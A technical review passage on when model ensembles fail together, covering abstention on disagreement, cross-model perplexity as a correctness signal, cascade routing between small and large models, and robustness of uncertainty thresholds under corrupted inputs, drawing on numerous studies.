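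Assuming a single common wrong answer is too simple for multiple choice. On MMLU-Pro, this version of the formula predicts identical failures on 41% of questions, compared with the observed 14.3%. Liu therefore allowed several competing wrong answers and measured their shares from labelled data. This reduced the average prediction error across the seven sets from 4.6 to 0.9 percentage points. The revised formula still underestimates the rate for OlympiadBench, predicting 2.2% compared with the observed 4.0%.

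The formula implies that all four models were wrong together on about half the questions in both GPQA and MMLU-Pro. If so, requiring unanimity reduced the joint failure rate from about 50% to 23% on GPQA and to 30% on MMLU-Pro. But it also greatly reduced coverage, and the remaining failure rates are too high for most uses.

### When the combined prediction's error misleads

Most risk–coverage studies measure the error rate of a single model or of the combined prediction. That rate approximates the joint failure rate reasonably well when nearly all errors are joint failures, and equals it under a unanimity rule. Otherwise, abstaining can lower one rate while raising the other.

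To see when this happens, let i be the share of joint failures that are identical, and let c be the share of inputs on which the members agree. If the operator declines every disagreement, identical failures are the only joint failures left, so

R = βi / c.

Abstaining when ensemble members disagree lowers the joint failure rate only if members agree less often on joint failures, where all of them are wrong, than on other inputs. On yes/no questions, members that are all wrong must give the same answer, so abstaining removes only inputs on which some member is right. This raises the joint failure rate among the remaining inputs.

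Suppose the 2,000 inputs in the two-group example are yes/no questions. The two members disagree on about 420, all at high entropy. If the operator settles each disagreement with a coin toss, the combined prediction is wrong on 25.1% of inputs. If the operator abstains on the disagreements instead, that error falls to 18.5%, but the joint failure rate rises from 14.6% to the same 18.5%. The operator's answers are more reliable only because abstaining removed errors that one member could have corrected.

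Multiple-choice data give a less extreme result. Regressions by Kim and colleagues on the Helm collection imply that two models of average accuracy from different companies agree on about 69% of all questions. When at least one is wrong, they agree 24% of the time. When both are wrong, they agree 60% of the time, as reported earlier. Together, these averages imply that abstaining whenever the two models disagree would cut the error rate on answered questions from about 29%, the average model's rate, to 14%, but would cut the joint failure rate only from about 16% to 14%. These figures are approximate because they combine averages over many pairs of models.

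It can also be impossible to tell from published figures whether abstaining raises or lowers the joint failure rate. When Liu's panel answered only the GPQA questions on which at least three of the four models agreed, it answered 62 and got 19 wrong. Six of these 19 were the unanimous errors described above. On the other 13, the fourth model may have been right or given a different wrong answer, so the joint failure rate could be anywhere from 10% to 31%. Requiring unanimity lowered the vote's error from 31% to 23%. Every error was then a joint failure, so the joint failure rate was also 23%, which could be a decrease or more than double the earlier rate.

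A curve for the combined prediction also depends on how well the ensemble combines its members. In the bearing-fault study, Leyva-Vazquez and colleagues compared abstention based on the ensemble's entropy and disagreement with abstention based on the confidence of one member, logistic regression, in its own answers. The ensemble did not clearly do better. Logistic regression was right on many recordings that the ensemble got wrong, so part of the ensemble's curve reflects errors introduced by averaging.

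Curves for a single model are an even less direct measure of joint failure, since another model might be right when that model is wrong. Ding plotted them for self-agreement on GPQA. GPT-4.1 had the worst curve of the three conditions, and 48% of its high-agreement answers were wrong.

### Scoring one model's answer with another

If members built in the same way share confident errors, an operator could try abstaining when differently built models disagree. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, proposed two ways of measuring such disagreement that take little compute. A generator model answers the question, then a second model, the verifier, processes the question and answer in a single pass without generating text.

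At each position in the answer, the verifier produces a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Cross-model perplexity uses the probability given to the token that the generator actually wrote. Take the logarithm of this probability at each position, average over the answer's T tokens, reverse the sign and exponentiate:

CMP = exp[−(1/T) Σ log p_v(token written)].

The result is 1 when the verifier gives every token a probability of 1, and grows as the probabilities fall. For a two-token answer with probabilities 0.5 and 0.02, it is 10.

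Cross-model entropy (CME) uses the same pass but averages the entropy of the verifier's token probabilities across positions. It is high when the verifier spreads probability over many tokens, regardless of which token the generator wrote at each position.

For a multiple-choice question, suppose the generator answers "B". The verifier might produce any of these probabilities:

| Verifier's probabilities for A, B, C, D | Cross-model perplexity | Cross-model entropy (bits) |
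|---|---|---|
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 100 | 0.24 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 4 | 2.00 |
| 0.01, 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.03 | 0.24 |

Perplexity is highest when the verifier strongly favors another answer, and entropy is highest when it favors none. If the right answer is A, the last row shows a confident shared error for which both scores are low.

Gorbett and Jana tested seven models with between 270 million and 8 billion parameters. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, cross-model perplexity detected the generator's errors better than the generator's own entropy for 12 of 15 pairs. Perplexity had a mean AUROC of 0.727, compared with 0.595 for entropy. Perplexity did very well for some pairs of similar size, such as when Qwen-7B scored answers from OLMo-7B. It reached an AUROC of 0.896 for that pair, while OLMo's own entropy was no better than chance.

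The advantage depends on the task. On school mathematics problems, cross-model perplexity scored 0.623 and the generator's entropy 0.584. On trivia questions with a supporting passage, the generator's entropy (0.732) beat cross-model perplexity (0.656) and nearly matched cross-model entropy (0.743). Without a passage, the generator's entropy beat both cross-model measures. This may be partly because cross-model perplexity penalizes unexpected wording as well as unexpected content, and a correct answer can be phrased in many ways.

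Wording may also explain one of the worst results. When Qwen-7B scored Mistral-7B's trivia answers, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.42, below chance. Gorbett and Jana attribute such failures to errors or knowledge gaps that the two models share. But perplexity computed from Mistral's own probabilities, without Qwen, had an even lower AUROC of 0.30.

Comparing the two models' answers directly works at least as well as using perplexity. Among pairs whose accuracies differed by more than five points, checking whether the answers matched had a mean AUROC of 0.756 on MMLU, against 0.749 for perplexity. On the mathematics problems, the figures were 0.898 and 0.623. The main advantage of perplexity is therefore that the verifier doesn't have to write out a solution.

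Some of this success comes from the verifier's accuracy, which was at least equal to the generator's in every pair tested. If the verifier were always right, every answer that matched its own would be correct. An operator with a much better second model might use that model's answer instead of abstaining.

Other tests of cross-model agreement have had mixed results. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) tried to predict errors by the model Qwen2.5-7B on 500 MMLU questions. Agreement among 100 of the model's own answers had an AUROC of 0.653. Agreement with two larger models from other families reached 0.788, even after the study reordered the options to rule out a shared preference for one letter. But a typical pair of other models gave no significant improvement over the 100 answers, and cross-model agreement did not improve predictions of errors by another model,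 Phi-3-mini.

On AIME 2024, Liu found that panels of different models were more accurate than repeated answers from one model, but their agreement was worse at separating right from wrong answers, with an AUROC 0.10 to 0.13 lower. This is weak evidence because the test had only 30 problems. Still, choosing models that differ more does not guarantee a better abstention signal.

The more serious limitation for joint failure is that the signal is strongest on errors the two models don't share. Gorbett and Jana also sorted MMLU questions by whether the generator OLMo-7B, the verifier Llama-3-8B, both or neither answered correctly. Mean cross-model perplexity was highest when only the generator was wrong, at about nine times its mean over the other three cases. If the two models are the ensemble, these errors are not joint failures. The study's coverage–accuracy curves, on which perplexity beat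 entropy for both MMLU and mathematics, show only the generator's accuracy. They are evidence that a second model helps an operator avoid the first model's errors, but they provide little evidence about errors that both make.

### The user-simulation study

*Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) separates shared error from disagreement more directly. Six language models answered 60 opinion questions as if they were people from each of 12 countries, and Zerhoudi compared the results with real surveys. The models estimated the share of a population that would choose each option, so the study tests numerical estimates rather than class labels.

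Zerhoudi examined levels, meaning the share choosing an option in one country, and contrasts, meaning the difference between two countries' shares. An estimate was invalid if it was off by more than ten percentage points after allowing for sampling error in both the survey and the simulation. It was unresolved if sampling error made it impossible to tell whether it was invalid.

Disagreement among the six models, measured as the average distance of their estimates from the mean, identified invalid contrasts with an AUROC of 0.87. The entropy of the ensemble's combined answers reached only 0.65. For levels, disagreement had an AUROC of 0.71.

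The comparison with entropy is less relevant to classifiers than it looks. A high-entropy estimate is correct when a population is evenly split, whereas a classifier's input has one right answer, so probability spread over several classes suggests uncertainty. Variation in the models' repeated answers, pooled over all six models, did as well as disagreement, with an AUROC of 0.88, so the result doesn't establish that an operator has to compare the models with one another. Uncertainty in the simulation also affected which estimates Zerhoudi could classify as valid or invalid. When Zerhoudi accounted only for the survey's sampling error in that decision, the AUROC for contrasts fell to 0.78.

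Declining the 20% of contrasts with the most disagreement reduced the invalid share of resolved contrasts from 63.7% to 54.8%. The reduction was small for such a high AUROC, mainly because there were far more invalid contrasts than declining 20% could remove. The published shares imply that more than nine in ten of the declined contrasts that the test could resolve were invalid. Of all the retained contrasts, 51% remained unresolved.

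Part of the error that disagreement misses is shared by all six models, so it cancels out when their predictions are compared, as with the judges' scores earlier. This shared error accounted for 58% of the variance in the models' errors on levels (95% interval 53% to 65%).

About 65% of this common error was also the same in every country. If the models overstate support for an option by 15 points in both Germany and Japan, the difference between the two countries is unaffected. This helps explain why disagreement worked better for contrasts, where less of the error is the kind that disagreement can't detect. Errors that the models shared but that varied between countries don't cancel, and they made up about a fifth of the original variance.

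Zerhoudi then estimated the constant error for each question from seven countries' survey answers and subtracted it from the estimates for the other five. The average error on levels fell by a third, from 0.194 to 0.129, while the models' disagreement didn't change.

The 63.7% and 54.8% are again error rates of the combined estimate. They are not quite joint failure rates, because the average can be invalid even when one of the six models is accurate.

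### Errors that every model shares

Using different models can reduce shared errors, but the models still won't disagree on the ones that remain. In Liu's data, the average error correlation was 0.68 for repeated answers from one model, 0.52 for models from the same family and 0.47 for models from different families. The last figure is still far from zero, and the unanimous errors on GPQA came from the cross-family panel.

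*Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021) describes ensembles that abstain when their members don't agree strongly enough. It proves that any answer they do give is unlikely to differ from the class most often predicted by models from the same training process. This makes the answers consistent, but they can still be wrong. If more than half of all such models would confidently call a dog in snow a fox, the most common prediction is "fox", so the ensemble is unlikely to give the correct answer.

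Comparing models' answers to yes/no questions cannot reveal errors that all the models share. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) asked four language models such questions about the world's writing systems and found 172 items on which all four gave the same wrong answer. In 80% of these, the models attributed a feature to a script that lacked it according to the reference data. One question, whether a script has a religious use, produced 75 of the 172 errors, which may partly reflect a disputable definition. Excluding that question leaves 97 shared errors.

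*Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measured identical failures in three-model ensembles on 200 multiple-choice radiology questions. All three members chose the same wrong option on 5.9% of questions, and on 6.5% when they also received passages retrieved from a radiology website. The difference is only about one question in 200, but there is no sign that retrieval reduced identical failures. Every model received the same passages, so a misleading one could have affected all three.

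Thresholds on each model's own confidence would not have cleanly separated these errors from correct answers either. Wind and colleagues tested 34 models without reference material and measured confidence from the entropy of repeated answers, scaled so that 100% means every answer was the same. Confidence averaged 94.9% on correct answers and 87.8% on wrong answers that could plausibly harm a patient. A threshold could still help somewhat, but averages this close suggest that one strict enough to exclude most harmful errors would also exclude many correct answers.

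An operator who knows which models tend to err together can give their agreement less weight. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) does this for language models that judge other models' responses, ranking examples lower when the judges that agree have correlated errors. Abstaining on low-ranked examples could catch shared errors that simple agreement would let through. But the right way to combine the judges varied with the pattern of their errors, so the method relies on a small set of trusted labels to choose between majority voting and several filters.

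## Does sending uncertain inputs to another model help?

An operator who abstains still needs an answer, and a cascade gets it from another model. In a two-model cascade, the first model classifies the input and the operator computes the prediction's uncertainty, for example as entropy. If the uncertainty is below a threshold, the operator keeps the first model's answer. Otherwise, a second model, usually larger and more expensive, classifies the input, and its answer replaces the first model's. Researchers call this handover deferral or escalation. Most cascades are meant to save money by running the expensive model on only some of the inputs.

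### How a cascade's errors divide

In *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) write the error rate of a two-model cascade as a sum of two parts:

cascade error = P(first model wrong, input kept) + P(second model wrong, input sent on).

The first part consists of the first model's errors on inputs where its confidence was too high to trigger the handover. Improving the second model does not reduce these errors. The second part depends on how well the second model performs on the inputs it receives.

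Both parts include joint failures, and separating them out gives

cascade error = β + P(only first wrong, kept) + P(only second wrong, sent on),

where β is the joint failure rate of the two models. Perfect routing would remove the last two terms. It would leave β, because neither model has the right answer.

In the earlier two-group example, a single member makes an expected 502 errors on 2,000 inputs, with 2 in the low-entropy group and 500 in the high-entropy group. In the high-entropy group, the member fails with probability 0.3 on half the inputs and 0.7 on the other half. Suppose the operator sends the whole high-entropy group to a second model.

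| Second model's failure probability on the two hard halves | Errors on kept inputs | Errors on sent inputs | Total | Total with a perfect choice between the two answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.7 (equally good) | 2 | 500 | 502 | 292 |
| 0.1 and 0.5 (better) | 2 | 300 | 302 | 192 |

The last column assumes that the models err independently on any given high-entropy input and both fail on the same two low-entropy ones. Sending inputs to the equally good model doesn't reduce the number of errors, because it corrects 210 of the first model's errors but replaces 210 right answers with wrong ones. The better model corrects 310 errors and replaces 110 right answers with wrong ones.

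The second model's average accuracy does not predict these results well. A second model that failed on 30% of inputs in both groups would be less accurate overall than the first model, which fails on 25.1%. The cascade would still make only 302 errors, because the second model would not receive the low-entropy inputs.

The joint failure rate can also be misleading. Two members of the original kind fail together on an expected 292 inputs. With a third equally good member, all three fail together on 187. But an operator who sends the high-entropy inputs to that third member and accepts its answers still makes 502 errors. An extra model makes it more likely that at least one model is right, which helps only if the operator uses that model's answer.

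### When to send an input on

Jitkrittum and colleagues prove that the best rule is to send an input x on when

P(second model right | x) − P(first model right | x) > c,

where c is the cost of running the second model, measured in accuracy. With c = 0.01, the operator will pay for up to 100 extra runs to correct one error. The difference on the left is the expected reduction in error from sending x on. In the example, it is 0.2 throughout the high-entropy group for the better model and zero for the equally good one.

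Entropy helps to estimate only the first model's chance of being right, not the second's. A rule based on the first model's confidence still gives the best trade-off between errors and computation if it ranks inputs in the same order as the difference between the two models' chances of being right. This happens, for instance, when the second model is equally reliable on every input.

The rule can fail when the second model's reliability varies. Suppose the second model fails with probability 0.05 on the easier half of the high-entropy group and 0.65 on the harder half, and the operator can send only 500 inputs. Sending the easier half would prevent 125 errors, but sending the harder half would prevent only 25. If entropy is higher on the harder half, an entropy threshold would select that half and prevent 100 fewer errors.

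Jitkrittum and colleagues give a similar warning about second models that are good at only some classes. They also warn about inputs with unreliable labels, on which both models are right only by chance. The first model's confidence is low on these inputs, so the cascade runs the second model, whose answer is no better.

This creates a tension with the argument that entropy finds joint failures because difficulty lies in the input itself. If that is true, the second model will also struggle on the inputs it receives. A formula that Chen derives for cascades makes the point exactly. Compare a cascade that sends a share b of inputs with one that sends the same share at random. Rearranged in terms of error rates, the formula gives the cascade's advantage in accuracy as

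b × [(first model's error rate on sent inputs − its average error rate) − (second model's error rate on sent inputs − its average error rate)].

For the equally good model in the example, both differences are 0.5 − 0.251 = 0.249, so they cancel. For the better model, the second difference is 0.3 − 0.151 = 0.149, so the advantage is 0.5 × (0.249 − 0.149) = 0.05, or five percentage points. Uncertainty is therefore most useful for routing when it identifies inputs that are unusually hard for the first model but not for the second. Ideally, different inputs are hard for each model, as in the earlier example of the daytime and night-time classifiers.

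Even so, Jitkrittum and colleagues note that confidence works remarkably well in practice. One reason may be that many routing mistakes do little harm. Sending an input to an equally reliable model uses an extra call but does not change the expected error. Jitkrittum and colleagues also trained small predictors of the difference between the two models, and report clear improvements when the second model was a specialist, the labels were noisy or the test data had changed.

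Warren and Dras (2025), in *Bi-directional Model Cascading with Proxy Confidence*, considered those improvements small and tried to estimate the larger model's reliability more directly. Their cascade sent multiple-choice questions from the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2 to the 70-billion-parameter version. A much smaller model predicted from each question how reliable the 70-billion version would be, without running it. A classifier then combined this prediction with the 13-billion version's internal states to estimate the chance that the 13-billion version was wrong and the 70-billion version was right.

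On the harder of two sets of school science questions, this cascade sent 8.6% of questions to the large model and matched the accuracy that routing by ordinary confidence achieved by sending 20%. It saved the most computation, 42.5% of the total, on yes/no questions, but routing there worked slightly better using the small model's internal states without the prediction about the large model. The prediction helped most on MMLU, where the cascade avoided sending many questions that both models were likely to get wrong. The proxy predicted the large model's correctness on MMLU from the question alone with an AUROC of 0.724.

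### The ceiling that joint failures set

Chen's study of 67 language models asks how much any method of choosing among models could gain. Since no choice among wrong answers can be right, the accuracy of a router, vote or cascade cannot exceed 1 − β. A router that found a right answer whenever one existed would reach this ceiling, and its gain over the best single model would be

possible gain = P(best model wrong) − β.

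A system that merges several drafts into a new answer could in principle exceed the ceiling.

Chen measured the possible gain on three kinds of question, using different numbers of models.

| | MATH-500 | Programming | GPQA, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 67 | 18 | 52 |
| Questions | 330 | 63 | 130 |
| Best single model | 83.6% | 82.5% | 84.6% |
| Joint failure rate, β | 5.2% | 7.9% | 0% |
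| Ceiling, 1 − β | 94.8% | 92.1% | 100% |
| Possible gain | 11.2 points | 9.6 points | 15.4 points |

The table doesn't support Chen's description of mathematics as a field where joint failures leave little to gain. Other models solved about two thirds of the problems that the best model missed, so choosing the right model is at least as large an obstacle as joint failure. The ceiling is also uncertain, ranging from 91.9% to 97.0% over the 95% interval for β.

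The 100% ceiling on GPQA is even less informative because guessing inflates it. If 52 models each guessed among four options, the chance that all of them missed a given question would be about three in ten million. A router cannot benefit from lucky guesses unless it can identify which guess is right.

The free-response version of GPQA removes most of this luck. Every model failed on 10 of the 79 questions, which lowers the ceiling to 87.3%. Average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%, and the best model's from 91% to 77%. Some of the change could come from the language models that graded the free responses, although they agreed well with one another. The multiple-choice format raised both the ceiling and the best model's accuracy, so the possible gain over the best model was similar in the two versions, at about 9 points with the options and 10 without them.

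Engineers often use the average correlation between pairs of models to decide whether combining them will help. The earlier example of three members showed that models with identical error rates and pairwise correlations can have different joint failure rates. Chen explains why the problem grows with the number of models. In the simple case described earlier, where a share π of questions defeats every model and each errs independently with probability a on the rest, the joint failure rate of m models is

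β = π + (1 − π)aᵐ.

With π = 0.05 and a = 0.2, two models fail together on 8.8% of questions, and the correlation between their errors is only 0.17. Adding more models reduces joint failure towards 5% but never below it. The common-factor model that Chen fitted to pairwise correlations predicts instead that joint failure will keep falling towards zero.

This would explain the gap reported earlier on MATH-500, where all 67 models failed together about 2.5 times as often as predicted. When Chen drew only pairs of models from the pool, the predictions were accurate, but the gap widened as the groups grew. On a harder set of 298 competition problems, all 67 models failed on 13, again more often than predicted.

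The study is a preprint by a single author, Chen, at the company KAIKAKU. Chen reports correcting mistakes, including a grading program error that put one model's accuracy off by 26 percentage points. The proof of the ceiling doesn't depend on the measurements, but the comparisons between types of question do, and they are based on few joint failures.

### Routers that read the question

To find out how much of the possible gain a router could capture, Chen used a smaller pool of 15 models on 480 questions from four fairly easy sets. The best single model, Claude Opus 4.8, got 92.3% right, and a perfect router would have got 96.7%. Chen tested four ways of choosing a model from the question's text:

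- A simple statistical model based on word frequencies captured 9% of the possible gain, with a 95% interval from −67% to 50%.
- A stronger one that predicted each model's chance of being right did slightly worse than always using the best model.
- One that directly predicted the best model for each question lost more accuracy than a perfect router would have gained.
- A language model, GPT-5-mini, read each question with a description of every model's strengths, and chose the best single model every time.

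Simple voting was no better. Across all groups of three models from the pool, a majority vote scored an average of two points below the group's best member on these questions and ten points below on a harder set. But when Chen compared groups of similar accuracy, three different models beat three answers from the best model by an average of 2.7 points.

None of the four routers used a model's uncertainty, so their failure shows only that it is hard to predict from a question's text which model will get it right. Chen separately tested a cascade that sent questions to Claude Opus 4.8 when GPT-5-nano was uncertain. GPT-5-nano was right on 74.8% of questions, and disagreement among five of its answers identified its errors with an AUROC of 0.899. On questions not used to set the threshold, the cascade was 11.4 percentage points more accurate than one that sent the same number of questions at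 random. When Chen added noise to the uncertainty score until its AUROC was close to 0.5, nearly all of the advantage disappeared.

That is good evidence that routing on uncertainty can save money. But the AUROC measures how well uncertainty predicts the cheap model's errors, whether or not the strong model also fails on those inputs. Chen's main experiments do not test whether uncertainty identifies inputs where both models fail.

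### Entropy against a difficulty baseline

A signal can look useful for routing just because it tracks question difficulty, which an operator might be able to estimate without running any model. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) tested for this in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* by comparing entropy with a difficulty baseline. To compute the entropy, they took ten answers from a small model for each question and grouped them by meaning.

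Their first test used 96 arithmetic problems. The baseline was the number of digits multiplied by the number of operations, both of which a simple program can read from the question. For the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, the baseline was the number of calculation steps in the reference solution. An operator would not have that solution, so this baseline is useful only for comparison. The GSM8K test used 250 questions and two versions of Google's Gemma-3, with 1 billion and 12 billion parameters.

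The table gives AUROCs, with two values where the researchers sampled the small model's answers twice.

| Questions to identify | Arithmetic: entropy | Arithmetic: difficulty | GSM8K: entropy | GSM8K: difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model wrong | 0.83, 0.87 | 0.84, 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| Small model wrong, large model right | 0.61, 0.67 | 0.56, 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| Large model wrong | 0.72, 0.71 | 0.79, 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
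| Both wrong (calculated) | 0.75, 0.73 | 0.81, 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.63 |

On arithmetic, entropy across ten samples from a language model identified the small model's errors no better than a baseline that counted digits and operations. Pishehvar and colleagues had initially accepted the arithmetic score of 0.83 as a success. On GSM8K, entropy beat the baseline by a wide margin, and a second set of 150 questions gave almost the same result. Without the baseline, the arithmetic and GSM8K results would have looked equally encouraging.

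Pishehvar and colleagues did not score entropy against joint failures, but their figures are enough to calculate the result. Let R be the number of questions the small model got right, E the number that only the large model got right, and B the number both got wrong. An AUROC multiplied by the number of pairs it compares gives the number of pairs in the right order. Counting those pairs gives

B(R + E) × AUROC(both wrong) = R(E + B) × AUROC(small wrong) − E(R + B) × AUROC(only large right) + EB.

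On GSM8K, R = 93, E = 50 and B = 107. The AUROC for joint failures was 0.70, and it was 0.74 with newly sampled answers to the same questions.

Entropy was a moderately good marker of joint failure on GSM8K. It beat the difficulty baseline by 0.07 in the first run and 0.10 in the second, compared with 0.22 and 0.19 when predicting the small model's errors. With 250 questions, leads of 0.07 to 0.10 could be partly chance. Most of what entropy added to difficulty helped to find errors that the large model could correct, which is useful for routing but does little to identify joint failures. On arithmetic, the difficulty baseline was the better marker of joint failure.

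Routing GSM8K questions by entropy improved accuracy. Sending 56% of them to the large model gave 52.8% accuracy, compared with 43.5% for sending the same share at random and 48.4% for using the large model alone. Choosing perfectly between the two models for each question would have given 57.2%.

Sampling ten answers from the small model on every question and sending 56% of the questions to the large model took 39% more compute than running the large model on everything, assuming compute is proportional to the number of parameters. Reducing the samples from ten to five barely changed the AUROC for detecting the small model's errors. With five samples, the two models together reached 52.0% accuracy and used slightly less compute than the large model alone.

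All of these GSM8K figures come from one pair of models that did surprisingly badly. The four-model panel described earlier got 97.3% of GSM8K questions right by majority vote, twice the large model's accuracy here. Pishehvar and colleagues limited answers to 256 tokens, which may have cut off some solutions and caused some of the joint failures.

They also tried to predict the large model's success directly, by looking up its results on similar questions. This worked well on arithmetic (AUROC 0.908) but was close to chance on GSM8K (0.518), a drop they had forecast. Similar arithmetic questions were almost always equally difficult, so the method was in effect looking up difficulty.

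Pishehvar and colleagues abandoned the experiment on PopQA, a set of questions about obscure facts, after a preliminary test. Both models were wrong on 72% of the questions, and the researchers concluded that the models lacked the facts. An operator would do better to abstain on such questions or look up the answers than to pay for a larger model.

### When only the smaller model is right

Some work on cascades assumes that sending an input to a larger model can waste money but cannot make the answer worse. In *I Know What I Don't Know*, Rabanser, Rauschmayr and colleagues (2025) explicitly assume that the small model gets wrong every input that the large model gets wrong. Their method trains the small model to spread its probability evenly over the classes when it is wrong, so that it sends more of the inputs it gets wrong to the large model.

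Under this assumption, β equals the large model's error rate. No cascade could then be more accurate than the large model alone, and sending more inputs to the large model could never lower a cascade's accuracy.

The GSM8K results contradict both predictions. On 22 of the 250 questions (8.8%), the small model was right and the large model was wrong. Accuracy peaked when the cascade sent 56% of questions to the large model. It fell when the cascade sent more, because the small model had already answered a growing share of the additional questions correctly. When the cascade sent 89% of questions, the large model replaced a right answer with a wrong one on one in twelve of those sent.

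Part of this arises because the study used the most common of ten answers from the small model but only one answer from the large model. When the small model was sampled only three times, the share of questions that it alone got right was 6.8%. That share was 2.1% in the arithmetic test and zero in the small PopQA trial, so the assumption is sometimes a fair approximation.

The assumption that every other model also fails where the strongest one does is less accurate for a large and varied pool. On MATH-500, where guessing rarely succeeds, Chen's best model missed 11.2% of all problems that at least one other model solved. An operator who relies on this assumption will give up any chance of correcting these errors.

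### Why sending more inputs can hurt

Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, used "decision models" to judge whether a text contained a particular type of error, such as a false fact or a contradiction. These models choose from a fixed set of verdicts and give each a probability. For each of five error types, the researchers built a cascade in which the most accurate model judged every text and passed its least confident cases to the next most accurate, which could pass some to a third.

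The best of these cascades beat its strongest member by 3.3 percentage points on false facts, 1.9 on fabricated claims and 2.0 on claims that conflicted with a supplied source, even though its other members were less accurate on average. These gains are in balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on texts with the error and on texts without it. A weaker model can evidently be more reliable on the cases that are hardest for the strongest one.

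For these three types of error, accuracy peaked when the strongest model passed 20% to 30% of its cases to later models, and declined when it passed on more. The strongest model judged those additional cases better than its successors did. For contradictions within a text, the best cascade passed on no cases, and for failures to follow instructions, the best cascade gained only 0.7 points. Liu and colleagues suggest that on these last two types the models' errors overlapped too much for a second model to help.

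The reported results favour the cascades because the best ones were chosen on the same texts used for reporting. However, when the share of texts to send was chosen on four fifths of the texts and tested on the rest, accuracy fell by at most about half a point. The best share ranged from none to nearly a third across the five types, so it still has to be chosen using labelled examples from the task at hand.

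Many errors were also too confident for any reasonable threshold to catch. Four of the five decision models made between 10% and 30% of their errors with at least 90% confidence, and the fifth made 47% of its errors that way. For gpt-6-sol, a larger general-purpose model the study used for comparison, the share was 69%. If a cascade started with gpt-6-sol and passed on only verdicts below 90% confidence, more than two thirds of gpt-6-sol's errors would never reach the next model.

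## Does the signal hold under changed data and deliberate attack?

An operator chooses an uncertainty threshold using labelled examples, then applies it to later inputs. If those inputs come from a new camera, a different hospital or worse weather, the members' error rates and entropies can both change. The threshold still works only if entropy rises on the inputs that every member newly gets wrong.

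When ensemble members fail together on changed inputs, entropy rises if they all become unsure or if they confidently give different answers. It stays low if they confidently agree on a wrong answer, because a shared error produces no disagreement. Afrin and Shihab showed this effect in judges' scores.

In the earlier two-group example, the operator answers the 1,000 low-entropy inputs out of 2,000, with a joint failure rate of 0.2%. Suppose fog then leaves the members unsure or in disagreement on 400 of those 1,000. The operator declines these as well, so coverage falls from 50% to 30%, but the joint failure rate among answered inputs stays near 0.2%. If fog instead leads both members to the same confident mistake on 100 of the 1,000, coverage stays at 50% and the joint failure rate rises to about 10%. Even without labels, the drop in coverage would warn the operator about the fog in the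 first case, but coverage would give no warning in the second.

### Corruption that makes members disagree

The 2023 study by Rosales and colleagues gives some early evidence that corrupted images make ensemble members disagree. It scored the disagreement among three members on each image, from 0 when all three agree to 1 when all three give different answers. The table gives the average scores for an ensemble of three different architectures on ordinary ImageNet photographs and four corrupted versions of them.

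| Images | Spread when the prediction was right | Spread when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.12 | 0.51 |
| Plasma pattern | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| Checkerboard | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Water drops | 0.35 | 0.74 |
| Lines | 0.37 | 0.77 |

Wrong predictions have a spread about 0.4 higher than correct predictions in every row, so disagreement probably still ranks errors above correct predictions under corruption. A fixed threshold is less reliable because the spread on correctly classified images triples when lines cover them. A threshold chosen on the original images would therefore reject many more correct predictions.

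The averages also put an upper bound on how often the members all gave the same wrong answer. An image scores 0 if the members are unanimous and at most 1 otherwise, so they were unanimous on at most 49% of the wrong predictions for original images and at most 23% for images with lines. But corruption also makes errors more common: ResNet-50, a standard network, classified 76% of the original images correctly and only 35% of those with lines. The members could therefore have agreed on a wrong answer for more images, even if such cases made up a smaller share of the errors.

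Shet, Liang and Zhang (2026), in *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation*, compared an ensemble's disagreement with a single network's confidence. Their networks outline brain tumours in MRI scans by classifying every voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) as inside or outside each tumour region. They trained three networks from different random starts, then degraded 271 held-out scans with noise, blur, uneven brightness and contrast changes.

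Severe uneven brightness reduced the single network's average overlap with the true outlines from 0.900 to 0.882, where 1 is a perfect match. Its mean uncertainty rose by only about 5%, while its calibration error, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy, rose by about 25%. The ensemble's disagreement, measured as the variance of the members' probabilities, rose by about 23% under uneven brightness and about 31% under severe blur. Noise and contrast changes barely affected the predicted outlines.

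Disagreement therefore gave a much clearer sign that the scans had changed. It became slightly worse at locating errors within a scan, with AUROC falling from about 0.87 to 0.86. That drop is too small to matter much, but the corruptions were mild, and Shet and colleagues did not test a fixed threshold.

The rise also does not show that disagreement finds joint failures. Each voxel either belongs to a tumour region or does not, so when members disagree about a voxel, at least one is right. On scans from patient groups absent from the training data, a related five-network ensemble tended to miss small lesions separate from the main tumour. If every member confidently misses such a lesion, disagreement will not reveal it. Shet and colleagues could not check for this, because the organisers of the challenge that supplied the scans did not release the information needed.

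### Thresholds that fail on changed inputs

Mitra, Kushwaha and Bießmann (2026), in *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations*, tested a cascade with a fixed threshold on degraded photographs. The cascade sent an image from a small network to a large one when the small network's top class had a probability below 70%. They trained both networks on clean photographs from CIFAR-10 and the hundred-class CIFAR-100, and used Rabanser and colleagues' method to teach the small network to be unsure when it is wrong.

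On CIFAR-10, visual noise cut the cascade's accuracy from 92% to between 38% and 58%, depending on severity. Part of the loss came from routing, which the researchers scored from 0 (sending images to the large network at random) to 1 (sending exactly the right ones). Noise lowered this score from 0.69 to about 0.35. They estimate that poor routing lost about 19 percentage points of accuracy that the large network could have recovered.

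That estimate is uncertain because the published figures conflict. At the mildest noise level, the large network was right on 84% of images and the small one on 67%, but the paper gives the difference as 27 points instead of 17. The cascade's reported accuracy of at most 58% would also be lower than either network's alone.

On CIFAR-100, severe noise reduced both networks to less than 10% accuracy. Even if they classified entirely different images correctly, both would be wrong on at least 80% of the images, and only abstaining would have helped on those.

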